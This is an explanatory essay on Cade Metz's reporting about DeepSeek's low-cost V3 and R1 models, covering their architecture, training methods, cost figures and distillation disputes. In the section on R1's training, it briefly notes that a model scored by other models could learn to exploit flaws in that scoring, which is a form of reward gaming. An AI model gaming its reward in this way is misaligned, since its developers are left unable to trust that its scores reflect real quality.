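# Cade Metz's reporting on DeepSeek and China's low-cost AI models

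## What Metz reported about DeepSeek in early 2025

Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, covers artificial intelligence. In January and February 2025 he wrote at least four articles, two of them with colleagues, about the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its engineers said they had trained a leading AI model with about 2,000 specialised chips and roughly $6 million of computing.

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to trade stocks. Liang Wenfeng founded High-Flyer with two university classmates in the mid-2010s. In April 2023 the fund announced a research group to work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to match people at most kinds of mental work. That July it made the group a separate company, headed by Liang. Liang is an engineering graduate who had never studied or worked outside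 mainland China, according to *What is China's DeepSeek and why is it freaking out the AI world?* (Rai and Purnell, 2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek for almost three years, until DeepSeek closed its first funding round in May 2026.

DeepSeek had released models since November 2023, but it was little known outside the field until it released two models a few weeks apart. DeepSeek-V3, a general chatbot model, came out on 26 December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on 20 January 2025. The figures of 2,000 chips and $6 million are for V3, while the stock market alarm came a week after R1's release.

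### Training, chips and weights

Chatbots are built on neural networks. Metz's February guide, which also ran in Malaysia as The Star's *How did DeepSeek build its AI with less money?*, defined these as mathematical systems that learn their skills by analysing enormous amounts of data. In practice, a neural network is a very long list of adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers feed in a stretch of text, have the network predict what comes next, compare the prediction with the real continuation, and adjust all the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this for weeks or months over a large part of the text on the internet. The final numbers are the model's weights, which hold everything it has learned.

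Nearly all of that work is multiplication, and a graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many multiplications at once. Nvidia and other chipmakers designed GPUs to draw video games, but AI researchers noticed about 15 years before Metz's guide that the same chips suited neural networks. Metz wrote that the best ones cost around $40,000 each and that sending data between them can use more electricity than running them. A company therefore saves a lot of money if it trains with fewer chips or moves less data between them.

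A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Matt Sheehan, in Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025), described R1 as working through a long chain of logic before answering, and credited OpenAI with pioneering the approach in 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September, about four months before R1.

DeepSeek also published the weights of both models for anyone to download. Metz's articles call this "open source," but "open weights" is more exact because DeepSeek did not release its training data. Outsiders can run or change V3 but cannot repeat its training. Rai and Purnell pointed out that Americans who worried about their data could run the models on their own machines and send nothing to servers in China.

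### The articles in order

The first article appeared on Thursday 23 January 2025 under the headline "How Chinese A.I. Start-Up DeepSeek Is Competing With Silicon Valley Giants". Metz wrote it with Meaghan Tobin, a colleague at the Times, and The Star later republished it as *How Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is competing with Silicon Valley giants* (2025). DeepSeek's V3 model, by then four weeks old, prompted the article. Metz and Tobin reported that the model did as well as anything on the market on the benchmark tests American companies use. They gave more weight to the number of chips involved. DeepSeek's engineers said in their research paper that they used about 2,000 Nvidia chips, while the leading companies used as many as 16,000 or more.

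Metz and Tobin's main point was that DeepSeek's model, trained with $6 million of computing, cast doubt on how much a company must spend to compete. Many experts and investors had concluded since 2022 that no company could keep up with the leaders without spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips. Chris V. Nicholson, an investor at Page One Ventures, told them that far more companies have $6 million to spend than have $100 million or $1 billion. Metz and Tobin also asked whether US limits on chip sales had pushed Chinese engineers to work more efficiently, and they devoted much of the article to open source.

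The cheapest system in the article was Sky-T1, which Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, built with his students for $450 of computing. On certain tests it rivalled o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Stoica and his students started from two open technologies that the Chinese company Alibaba had released. Metz and Tobin reasonably cautioned that such techniques were unlikely to yield anything better than the leading systems. The $450 is also not directly comparable with DeepSeek's figure, which is for training V3 from the start, because someone else had already paid for most of what Sky-T1 could do.

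DeepSeek did not answer the reporters' requests for comment. The reporters relied on the company's paper, outsiders, and Zihan Wang, an engineer who had worked on an earlier DeepSeek model. Wang told them that DeepSeek also hires people with no background in computer science to help its models write poetry and answer questions from China's college entrance exam.

Metz and Tobin's article came out three days after R1's release. They mentioned the model in one sentence, calling it "an impressive reasoning model". Part of the reporting evidently predates R1. A photograph published with the article shows Reuven Cohen, a technology consultant who was using V3 to save money, at home in Ontario on 15 January, five days before the release.

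On Monday 27 January, technology shares fell around the world. Nvidia's dropped 17%, cutting the company's value by $589 billion, a stock market record according to Rai and Purnell. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the loss at more than $600 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, also fell sharply. Rai and Purnell explained that investors had bet for two years that better AI would need ever more advanced chips, and DeepSeek seemed to have done without them. But Meta, which buys AI chips in huge numbers and stood to save money if training became cheaper, opened lower and closed higher. By then DeepSeek's phone app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

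The second article, *What to Know About DeepSeek and How It Is Upending A.I.*, came out the same day. Metz wrote it alone, as a set of questions and answers for readers who had never heard of the company. The Times also used the headline "What is DeepSeek? And How Is It Upending A.I.?" Metz explained how a little-known start-up could have such an effect, mostly by repeating the comparison of 2,000 chips with 16,000. He added a short account of how DeepSeek had managed with so few, and quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who had compared the moment to Sputnik.

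Metz asked why the market had taken a month to react to DeepSeek's V3 paper. He pointed to R1, which impressed the experts. Over the following days, investors panicked as they grasped the importance of what DeepSeek had done. He also noted that large numbers of chips would remain useful, since a company with more chips can run more experiments. That is a reason to doubt investors' bet that Monday, because a lab that learns to train cheaply may spend the savings on more training.

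Metz and Mike Isaac wrote the third article, which The New York Times (2025) published on 29 January. It covered Meta, which had freely shared its Llama models since 2023 and now saw a Chinese company have great success with the same strategy.

In the same week, the Times reported OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Took All of its Data Without Consent* (2025) quotes OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois's statement to the Times but doesn't name a reporter, so it doesn't show whether Metz wrote the story. On 23 February 2026, Metz reported that the American AI company Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of harvesting data from its model Claude. The Times has its own interest in these disputes because it has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use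 of its articles in AI systems. Metz and Tobin disclosed the lawsuit and the two companies' denials in their January article.

The last of the four, "How Did DeepSeek Build Its A.I. With Less Money?", is the guide that supplied the definitions of neural networks and GPUs above. It appeared in February, and The Star's copy is dated 15 February. Metz turned from the market fall to the engineering, again using questions and answers, and everyday comparisons in place of technical terms. He concluded that DeepSeek had combined several clever methods, that other serious laboratories had the people to match them, and that AI would become much cheaper to build because DeepSeek had shared what it did. He also considered why richer companies had not done it first. Some may have been using the same methods in private, he wrote. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence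 in Seattle, told him that companies also feared losing millions on an experiment that fails.

### Where the accounts differ

The four articles share most of their facts, and Metz reused some sentences almost word for word. But the 27 January article contradicts the 23 January one on two points about the company.

Metz and Tobin wrote that "DeepSeek does not make any products for consumers" and that this left its engineers free to concentrate on research. Four days later, Metz wrote that DeepSeek had released its first free chatbot app on 10 January. The earlier statement was therefore wrong when the Times published it, because the app had already been out for thirteen days. DeepSeek had said in 2024 that it was focusing on research and had no immediate commercial plans, and the reporters may have been relying on that statement.

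The mistake matters because Metz and Tobin inferred from it that DeepSeek's technology was exempt from the strictest part of China's AI regulations, which requires products for the public to comply with the government's controls on information. That requirement did apply to DeepSeek's app, which anyone could download. Rai and Purnell reported on 27 January that the chatbot deflected questions about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and would not discuss President Xi Jinping in detail, as it would Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister.

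The earlier article is more accurate about the chips. In it, Metz and Tobin wrote that High-Flyer had put its trading profits into thousands of Nvidia chips by 2021. Metz's second article also dated the purchase to 2021 but named DeepSeek, which did not exist until 2023, as the buyer. The buyer was High-Flyer, which opened a computing cluster in 2021 and reportedly acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for it. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* likewise reports that Liang, as a hedge fund founder, took 10,000 Nvidia chips with him into AI research. The error probably came from an ambiguous pronoun in the first article, where the sentence about the purchase starts with "it" just after a sentence that names both companies. Only the mention of profits makes clear that "it" means High-Flyer.

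The error makes DeepSeek look older than it was. It also obscures that the company started with a rich hedge fund's computing cluster, rather than having to save up for its own chips.

Metz's account of the market fall also changed, though he never contradicted himself outright. On 23 January he wrote mainly about V3 and mentioned R1 only in passing. On 27 January he still took the facts about chips from V3, but presented R1 as the cause of the panic. The February guide doesn't mention R1. It opens by recalling that markets fell after DeepSeek said it had built one of the world's most powerful systems with far fewer chips than experts thought possible. DeepSeek had said so on 26 December, 32 days before the fall, and somebody who read only the guide would not learn that a second model and a hugely popular app came in between. The 27 January version is more informative because it at least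 tries to explain the delay, although it credits R1 with an effect that was probably due in part to the app's success.

Metz's handling of DeepSeek's own claims also changed slightly. In January he and Tobin wrote that the engineers "said they needed only about" $6 million of computing. By February Metz stated the figure without attributing it to them, though he explained further down that it covered only the training of the final version.

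## How DeepSeek trained with fewer chips, and how Metz explained it

Metz's February guide, which The Star reprinted, attributes DeepSeek's savings to a design called mixture of experts, to storing numbers in fewer bits, and to unusually skilful programming of GPUs. He drew on the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published with V3. He identified the right methods, but he was wrong about where the experts produce savings, and he described one expert as having a function it doesn't have.

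### Mixture of experts

Metz explained that companies usually built a single neural network that learned everything. DeepSeek instead split the system into smaller networks, perhaps as many as 100, with "one for poetry, one for computer programming" and so on. It added a "generalist" network that covered each subject in less depth and helped coordinate the specialists, much as an editor oversees reporters.

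V3 represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of 7,168 numbers, and 61 layers adjust the list in turn. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. In each layer from the fourth on, DeepSeek replaced that network with 256 small "routed" experts and one "shared" expert. V3 therefore has 58 sets of experts, with nearly 15,000 routed experts in all, and it selects routed experts from each set anew for every token.

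A learned score decides the selection. Each routed expert has its own list of 7,168 numbers. The model multiplies the token's list by the expert's list, entry by entry, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1. It keeps the eight experts with the highest scores and skips the other 248. Dividing each of the eight scores by their sum gives weights g₁ to g₈, which add up to 1. The output is then:

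h = u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + g₂E₂(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

Here u is the token's list as it arrives, S is the shared expert, and E₁ to E₈ are the chosen routed experts.

Metz's generalist is the shared expert, which is one more term in the formula's sum. It processes every token, but it doesn't receive the other experts' results or pass anything between them. In a newsroom, the scoring step would be the editor who assigns the work, and the shared expert would be a reporter who contributes to every story.

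Metz described the generalist as DeepSeek's trick for making the method work, and it did help. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), the paper that introduced the design, found that setting aside one shared expert improved results on most benchmarks, and that using two or four instead of one made little difference. Splitting the experts into smaller ones also helped, which Metz didn't mention. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) explains that small experts can be combined more flexibly. Mixtral, an earlier model from the French company Mistral, picks two experts out of eight, which allows 28 combinations, while picking eight out of 256 allows about 410 trillion.

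The saving comes from using only some of the experts for each token. V3 has 671 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and each token uses about 37 billion of them, or 5.5%. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025), based on direct work with the released weights, describes the same layout. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from DeepSeek, puts training at about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model, a dense model with 405 billion parameters.

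Metz instead attributed the saving to reduced data traffic. He wrote that a single network was expensive because its chips had to exchange enormous amounts of data, and that experts concentrating on their own fields would exchange less. For V3, nearly the opposite is true. Each layer's routed experts are spread across 64 GPUs, so a token's data must travel to the chips that hold its eight experts, and the results must travel back. DeepSeek's engineers reported that this traffic would have taken about as long as the computing. Dense models that run across many chips also have heavy traffic, and DeepSeek did avoid one heavy form of it by using less memory. But using experts reduced the arithmetic while creating a communication problem that DeepSeek had to solve separately.

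### Whether experts have subjects

The name "mixture of experts" suggests one expert for poetry and another for physics, and DeepSeek's evidence gives this idea modest support. Appendix C of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* charts how much each expert was used on texts from three fields, and some experts were used more for one field than for another. However, the engineers measured this on two test models of 16 billion parameters, not on V3, to compare two ways of dividing work among experts.

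Outside researchers have since studied R1, which has the same architecture as V3. *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, sometimes with the same meaning and sometimes not. R1 reused more experts when the meaning matched, and the difference was larger than in Mixtral. R1's choice of experts therefore depends partly on meaning, though the sense of one word is much narrower than a school subject.

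The best support for Metz comes from *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025), which found that some of R1's experts matter more for a given field. Five worked examples were enough to identify over 90% of them, and the selection carried over between four sets of competition mathematics problems. But that study kept the top 128 experts for a field, half the number in a layer, so R1 would have many "mathematics experts" rather than one.

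*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found much less division by subject in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a smaller relative of V3 with 64 routed experts in each layer. In the layers the paper describes in detail, three or four routed experts took 61% to 71% of the total weight across nine groups of exam subjects. When the researchers switched off these few experts in a single layer, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% or lower. The paper probably overstates how little the experts divide by subject, because the researchers generally read the experts' scores at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end alike whatever their subject. They also did not systematically switch off other experts for comparison.

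Studies of other developers' models suggest what experts do instead. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 text features that best predicted when a model would choose a given expert and grouped them by meaning. In two models, the features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with one for an expert with a single subject and about 17 for a random assignment. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that some experts in the late layers of one of those models had jobs as narrow as closing brackets in mathematical typesetting.

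The subject of a text influences which experts process it, but there is no sign that any expert handles a subject alone. Metz's explanation is tolerable shorthand for newspaper readers, but it wrongly suggests that researchers divided the fields among the experts. Any specialisation in V3 developed during training.

### Eight-bit numbers

Metz's second explanation was that DeepSeek used less precise numbers, much as people usually shorten pi to 3.14 and still get a good enough answer. Chips typically multiply numbers that fit into 16 bits of memory, he wrote, but DeepSeek squeezed each number into 8 bits.

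The comparison conveys the idea but understates how rough 8-bit numbers are. The usual 16-bit format, BF16, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the size of the number and seven for its digits. It stores pi as 3.140625, so chips were already using roughly 3.14. DeepSeek's 8-bit format, E4M3, has four bits for size and only three for digits. From 2 to 3.75 it can hold just eight values, spaced 0.25 apart, so pi becomes 3.25, an error of about 3.5%.

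Range is a worse problem than rounding. E4M3 can't hold anything above 448, and it turns numbers below about 0.001 into zero. Engineers therefore rescale a whole table of numbers before storing it, so that the largest entry becomes 448. A single unusually large value can then cause small entries to be lost. If the largest entry is 1,000, rescaling divides everything by about 2.2, so an entry of 0.001 becomes 0.00045 and is stored as zero.

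DeepSeek addressed this by rescaling small groups of numbers separately. A group is 128 numbers from one token for the data passing through the network, and a 128-by-128 block for the weights. An outlier now reduces accuracy only within its own group. In a group whose largest entry is 1, the same 0.001 is rounded to about 0.00098.

Metz added that DeepSeek "stretched the answer across 32 bits" when it multiplied the numbers. This is broadly right, but the extra precision matters for adding the products together. Each result in a neural network is the sum of thousands of products, and small products get lost when the running total keeps too few digits. For example, repeatedly adding 0.4 to 1,234 never changes the total if it keeps only four digits. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits while it adds up products of 8-bit numbers. In a preliminary test on sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors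 of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moves the partial sum into a 32-bit total after every 128 products. A sum over a token's full list of 7,168 numbers needs 56 transfers.

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy multiplication, where the format can in theory double the speed. It kept higher precision for attention, the scoring of experts and several other sensitive steps, as well as for the master copy of the weights.

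To measure the effect of the rounding, the engineers trained two test models both ways, one with about 16 billion parameters and one with about 230 billion, and compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss with 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result, a gap the engineers considered within the normal randomness of training. This is good evidence about V3 but not a direct test, which would have required training V3 twice. The larger test model was about a third of V3's size and was trained on about 6% as much text.

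### What the guide passes over

"Many companies have struggled with this method," Metz wrote of mixture of experts, without saying why. One reason is that the scores tend to favour a few experts. Those experts get more training and then receive even more tokens, while the others stay undertrained and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse.

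DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler correction. Each expert has a small adjustment that is added to its score only when the model picks the top eight. After each training step, the system lowers the adjustment by 0.001 if the expert had too many tokens and raises it by 0.001 if it had too few. An expert that scores 0.600 but has been overloaded for ten steps is ranked at 0.590, so the model picks an expert at 0.595 ahead of it. The weights g₁ to g₈ still come from the original scores, so the correction doesn't distort the output. On a test model of about 229 billion parameters, the change raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

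Metz covered the traffic between chips only in general terms, when he praised the engineers for "very complicated computer code that tells GPUs what to do." Much of that code dealt with the communication problem that the model's experts had created, which the H800's slow links made harder. If the chips had alternated between computing and sending data, they would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, works on two batches of text at once, so that one batch's data can travel while the chips compute on the other. The engineers also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for handling traffic, and limited each token to experts on at most four of the eight machines that hold a layer's experts. With these measures, nearly all of the communication took place while the chips were computing. Wang and Kantarcioglu point to later work showing that DualPipe's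 two-directional schedule, which requires a second copy of the model's parameters, was unnecessary.

The guide also leaves out V3's compressed attention. When a model writes, it reads stored data about every earlier token. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576 and reconstructs what it needs from them. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, according to Zhao and colleagues. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs about 9 gigabytes and the Llama model about 66. Compression mostly makes the model cheaper to run, so Metz had some reason to leave it out of an article about the cost of building one.

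### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is the larger omission, because without it readers can't learn from the guide how DeepSeek taught a model to reason. The company described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The engineers began with V3's base version, which had learned only to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. For R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, the engineers scored answers by fixed rules and gave the model no examples of good reasoning. A mathematics answer earned a reward if the final result was correct, and code earned one if it passed a set of tests. A minor rule required the model to put its reasoning between set markers.

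A reward means little without a standard of comparison, since a correct answer to an easy question deserves less credit than one to a hard question. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how well the first should do. DeepSeek saved that expense by having the model answer each question 16 times and comparing the answers with one another. An answer with reward r receives the score

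A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 15 are right, each scores only +0.26, while the one wrong answer scores −3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the answers don't differ and the question teaches the model nothing.

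Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer as it began to check its work and try alternatives. The result is strong evidence that rewards for correct answers can produce long reasoning without human examples to copy. However, R1-Zero may not have learned to reason from scratch, because V3's training text already contained a great deal of worked mathematics and code.

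R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers, including ordinary writing. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 math exam, barely above R1-Zero, but it scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, compared with R1-Zero's 24.7. For tasks such as writing, which fixed rules can't grade, the engineers used other models to score the answers. They did this only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

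The omission makes even the account of V3 incomplete. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base version, and it used an early internal R1 model to write mathematics, coding and logic answers for the final stage of training the public version of V3.

### Why other companies had not done it

The technical papers don't rule out Metz's suggestion that some laboratories were already using the same methods in private. Zhao and colleagues say only that no open-source large model before V3 had been trained with 8-bit numbers, although Nvidia's software had supported them for some time. DeepSeek published its mixture-of-experts design in January 2024 and combined it with compressed attention in DeepSeek-V2 that May. By January 2025, when DeepSeek surprised some competitors, a good part of its method had been public for eight months.

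Metz's other explanation was the fear of costly failure, which he had heard about from Dettmers, whose research on low-precision training DeepSeek's engineers cite. Metz wrote that finding such a breakthrough takes millions of dollars in electrical power, "if not billions". The higher figure is hard to believe. V3's final training run used 2,048 GPUs for about 57 days. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling, and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost about $400,000, less than the chips and staff.

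Dettmers's point still holds, and DeepSeek's papers record some of the failures. When the engineers tried a simpler way of grouping numbers for 8-bit training, a test model of 16 billion parameters broke down. They also designed a new number format for sending data between chips and found it accurate, but dropped it because the conversion could have added 50% to 100% to the communication time. Zhao and colleagues describe a routine that kept such losses small. The team tested each method on small models, made limited adjustments on larger ones, and then combined everything in a single full run. Methods that had worked in small tests could still have failed together at full scale, but they didn't, and the engineers reported that they never had to restart V3's training from an earlier saved copy.

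## What the six-million-dollar figure covers

In the January article that The Star reprinted, Metz and Tobin wrote that DeepSeek's engineers said they needed about $6 million in "raw computing power" to build V3. That was about a tenth of what Meta had spent on its latest AI technology. The article doesn't explain that this figure leaves out salaries, data and earlier research.

Near the end of the February guide, in The Star's copy, Metz wrote that DeepSeek's engineers had reported further spending on earlier research and experiments. He added that "the same is true of any cutting-edge AI project." That is a fair defense of using the figure to compare companies' final training runs, but a poor defense of using it to estimate how much money a new company needs to compete, as the investor Chris Nicholson did in January.

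### From GPU-hours to dollars

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates its figure by multiplying the number of GPU-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Each trillion tokens of text took 180,000 GPU-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million. Preparing the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, took 5,000.

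2.664 + 0.119 + 0.005 = 2.788 million GPU-hours

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

On 2,048 chips, that is 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. The $2 rent is hypothetical, because DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. The engineers wrote in the same paragraph as the total that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation experiment, engineers change one part of the design to see what difference it makes.

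### The comparison with Meta

Metz didn't name the Meta model he meant, but it was probably Llama 3.1 405B, the company's largest at the time. Meta reported using 30.84 million GPU-hours to train it on H100 chips, which calculate as fast as the H800. That is 11 times V3's total and comes to about $62 million at the same rent of $2 per GPU-hour, so Metz's "one-tenth" is right for the final training run. His comparison of 2,000 chips with 16,000 understates the gap because Meta's chips also ran for longer.

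Most of the difference comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Llama 3.1 405B needed nearly ten times as much arithmetic per token as V3 and trained on slightly more text, so its training took about ten times as much in total. That leaves only about 10% for everything else, including the 8-bit numbers and the elaborate scheduling. Those methods may have mattered more than that figure suggests, since DeepSeek had to overcome slower links between its chips just to keep pace with Meta.

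The same arithmetic can be used to check DeepSeek's count of GPU-hours. Training V3 took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so by that count each chip performed nearly 390 trillion per second during the main stage. This is about 39% of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit numbers, and Meta achieved roughly 340 trillion. DeepSeek's figure is therefore plausible for a well-run cluster. However, the check relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of text. Dario Amodei pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens.

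### The cost of R1, and of Sky-T1

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model, but included one in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which Nature published in September 2025. The engineers used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
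| V3, all stages | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1-Zero and R1 together | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 is the cost of adding reasoning to an existing model, V3's base version, which had taken 2.783 million GPU-hours to train. The computing for both comes to about $5.9 million. That total excludes the team's earlier experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which the paper mentions but doesn't give a cost for.

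DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 also almost certainly leaves out the cost of training an early R1 model that generated some of V3's post-training examples. DeepSeek counts only 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training, and training the released R1 took eight times as many.

The $450 cost of Sky-T1, the Berkeley system, is an extreme example of this way of counting. It covered only the last step, in which Stoica and his students trained one Alibaba model on worked examples generated by another.

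### Two outside estimates

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, published the best-known alternative figure in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), four days after the market fall. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, a family that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million. They called the $6 million headline "wrong" because it gave one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

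The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of all the machines, which the two companies also used for trading, research and serving customers. If the machines last four years and the operating cost covers the whole period, 50,000 GPUs provide about 1.75 billion GPU-hours at roughly $1.45 each. V3's final run would have used about 0.16% of those hours. Even on SemiAnalysis's numbers, DeepSeek's assumed $2 an hour isn't suspiciously low. The cost of developing V3, including experiments, failures and salaries, lies somewhere between the two figures, and DeepSeek has never published it.

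SemiAnalysis, which sells research on this market, charges for the detailed model behind its estimate, so most readers can't check its chip count. Patel and colleagues at the firm also guessed badly about R1, writing that DeepSeek had kept quiet about the model's computing because the amount would show that it owned more GPUs than people believed. R1 turned out to have used 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3.

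Their criticism is fair when applied to the headlines but not to DeepSeek, which had stated the exclusion in its report a month earlier. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* also notes that DeepSeek counted the cost of renting chips, not buying them, and finds it hard to accuse the company of understating its costs given how little it has disclosed.

Amodei accepted the $6 million figure but disputed what people compared it with. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote his essay to argue for stricter limits on chip sales to China. A cheap Chinese model could be used against that argument, so he had a reason to make V3 look ordinary. But he also disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model he considered better than V3, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, a much smaller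 gap than in the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

He then argued that a saving of this size was to be expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. He also said V3 was weaker than the best American models, a gap he equated to a twofold difference in cost. Together these would make a model like V3 about eight times cheaper to train than American models a year older, so he considered V3 at best "on-trend".

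The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which Amodei called a guess. He cited a published 2020 estimate from his own team of 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, the expected saving is only about 3.4-fold, and V3 beats the trend. Amodei had reasons to choose a higher rate, because the older estimate left out improvements in hardware and in how efficiently it was run, and progress had probably sped up. He makes a good case that V3 was not a freak result, but a weaker case that it was merely average.

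Amodei also repeated the figure of 50,000 chips, valued them at about $1 billion, and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories. He took the chip count from SemiAnalysis's reporting and warned that it might not be true, so his essay isn't independent confirmation. His guess about the cost of R1 was better than SemiAnalysis's. He wrote that producing it from V3 "was probably very cheap", and DeepSeek's later figures support this.

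### Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI

If V3 or R1 learned from the answers of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI's complaint about distillation suggests, DeepSeek benefited from research that OpenAI had funded and that the $6 million does not cover. Sky-T1 benefited from Alibaba's research in much the same way, but Alibaba had offered its models for such use, while OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs.

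Public evidence of distillation was thin in early 2025. The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating, and that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought distillation was possible. OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to ban accounts it suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it investigated, according to ChannelNews' *US Agencies Accuse Chinese AI Firms Of Large-Scale Model Distillation*. But OpenAI didn't publish records showing how much data DeepSeek had taken, or whether any of it went into V3 or R1.

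The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* considers distillation likely because the alternative, paying people to judge a model's answers, is expensive. To test this, it proposes training new models on the outputs of several existing ones, then checking whether DeepSeek's models share the linguistic habits the new models pick up.

DeepSeek answered in the version of the R1 paper that went through Nature's peer review. Its engineers wrote that they trained V3's base version only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly, but they denied deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pre-training. That denial covers only the base version. For R1's later training, the paper describes about 600,000 reasoning examples that an intermediate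 version of R1 wrote and about 200,000 others, largely from V3's own training data. DeepSeek hasn't released the data, so nobody outside the company can confirm this account.

The strongest evidence that DeepSeek didn't copy OpenAI's reasoning is R1-Zero, which had no examples to imitate. OpenAI's o1 also showed users only its final answers, as Amodei noted, so its reasoning was hard to copy. DeepSeek could still have used OpenAI's outputs to teach V3 other skills.

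The accusations grew more specific in 2026, but they mostly concern later models. Rowe (2026) reported in *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* that Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those totals cover three Chinese companies, and Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1%, to DeepSeek. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic's report was the most detailed from any of the three leading American companies. The State Department then raised the matter with other governments in a diplomatic cable. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

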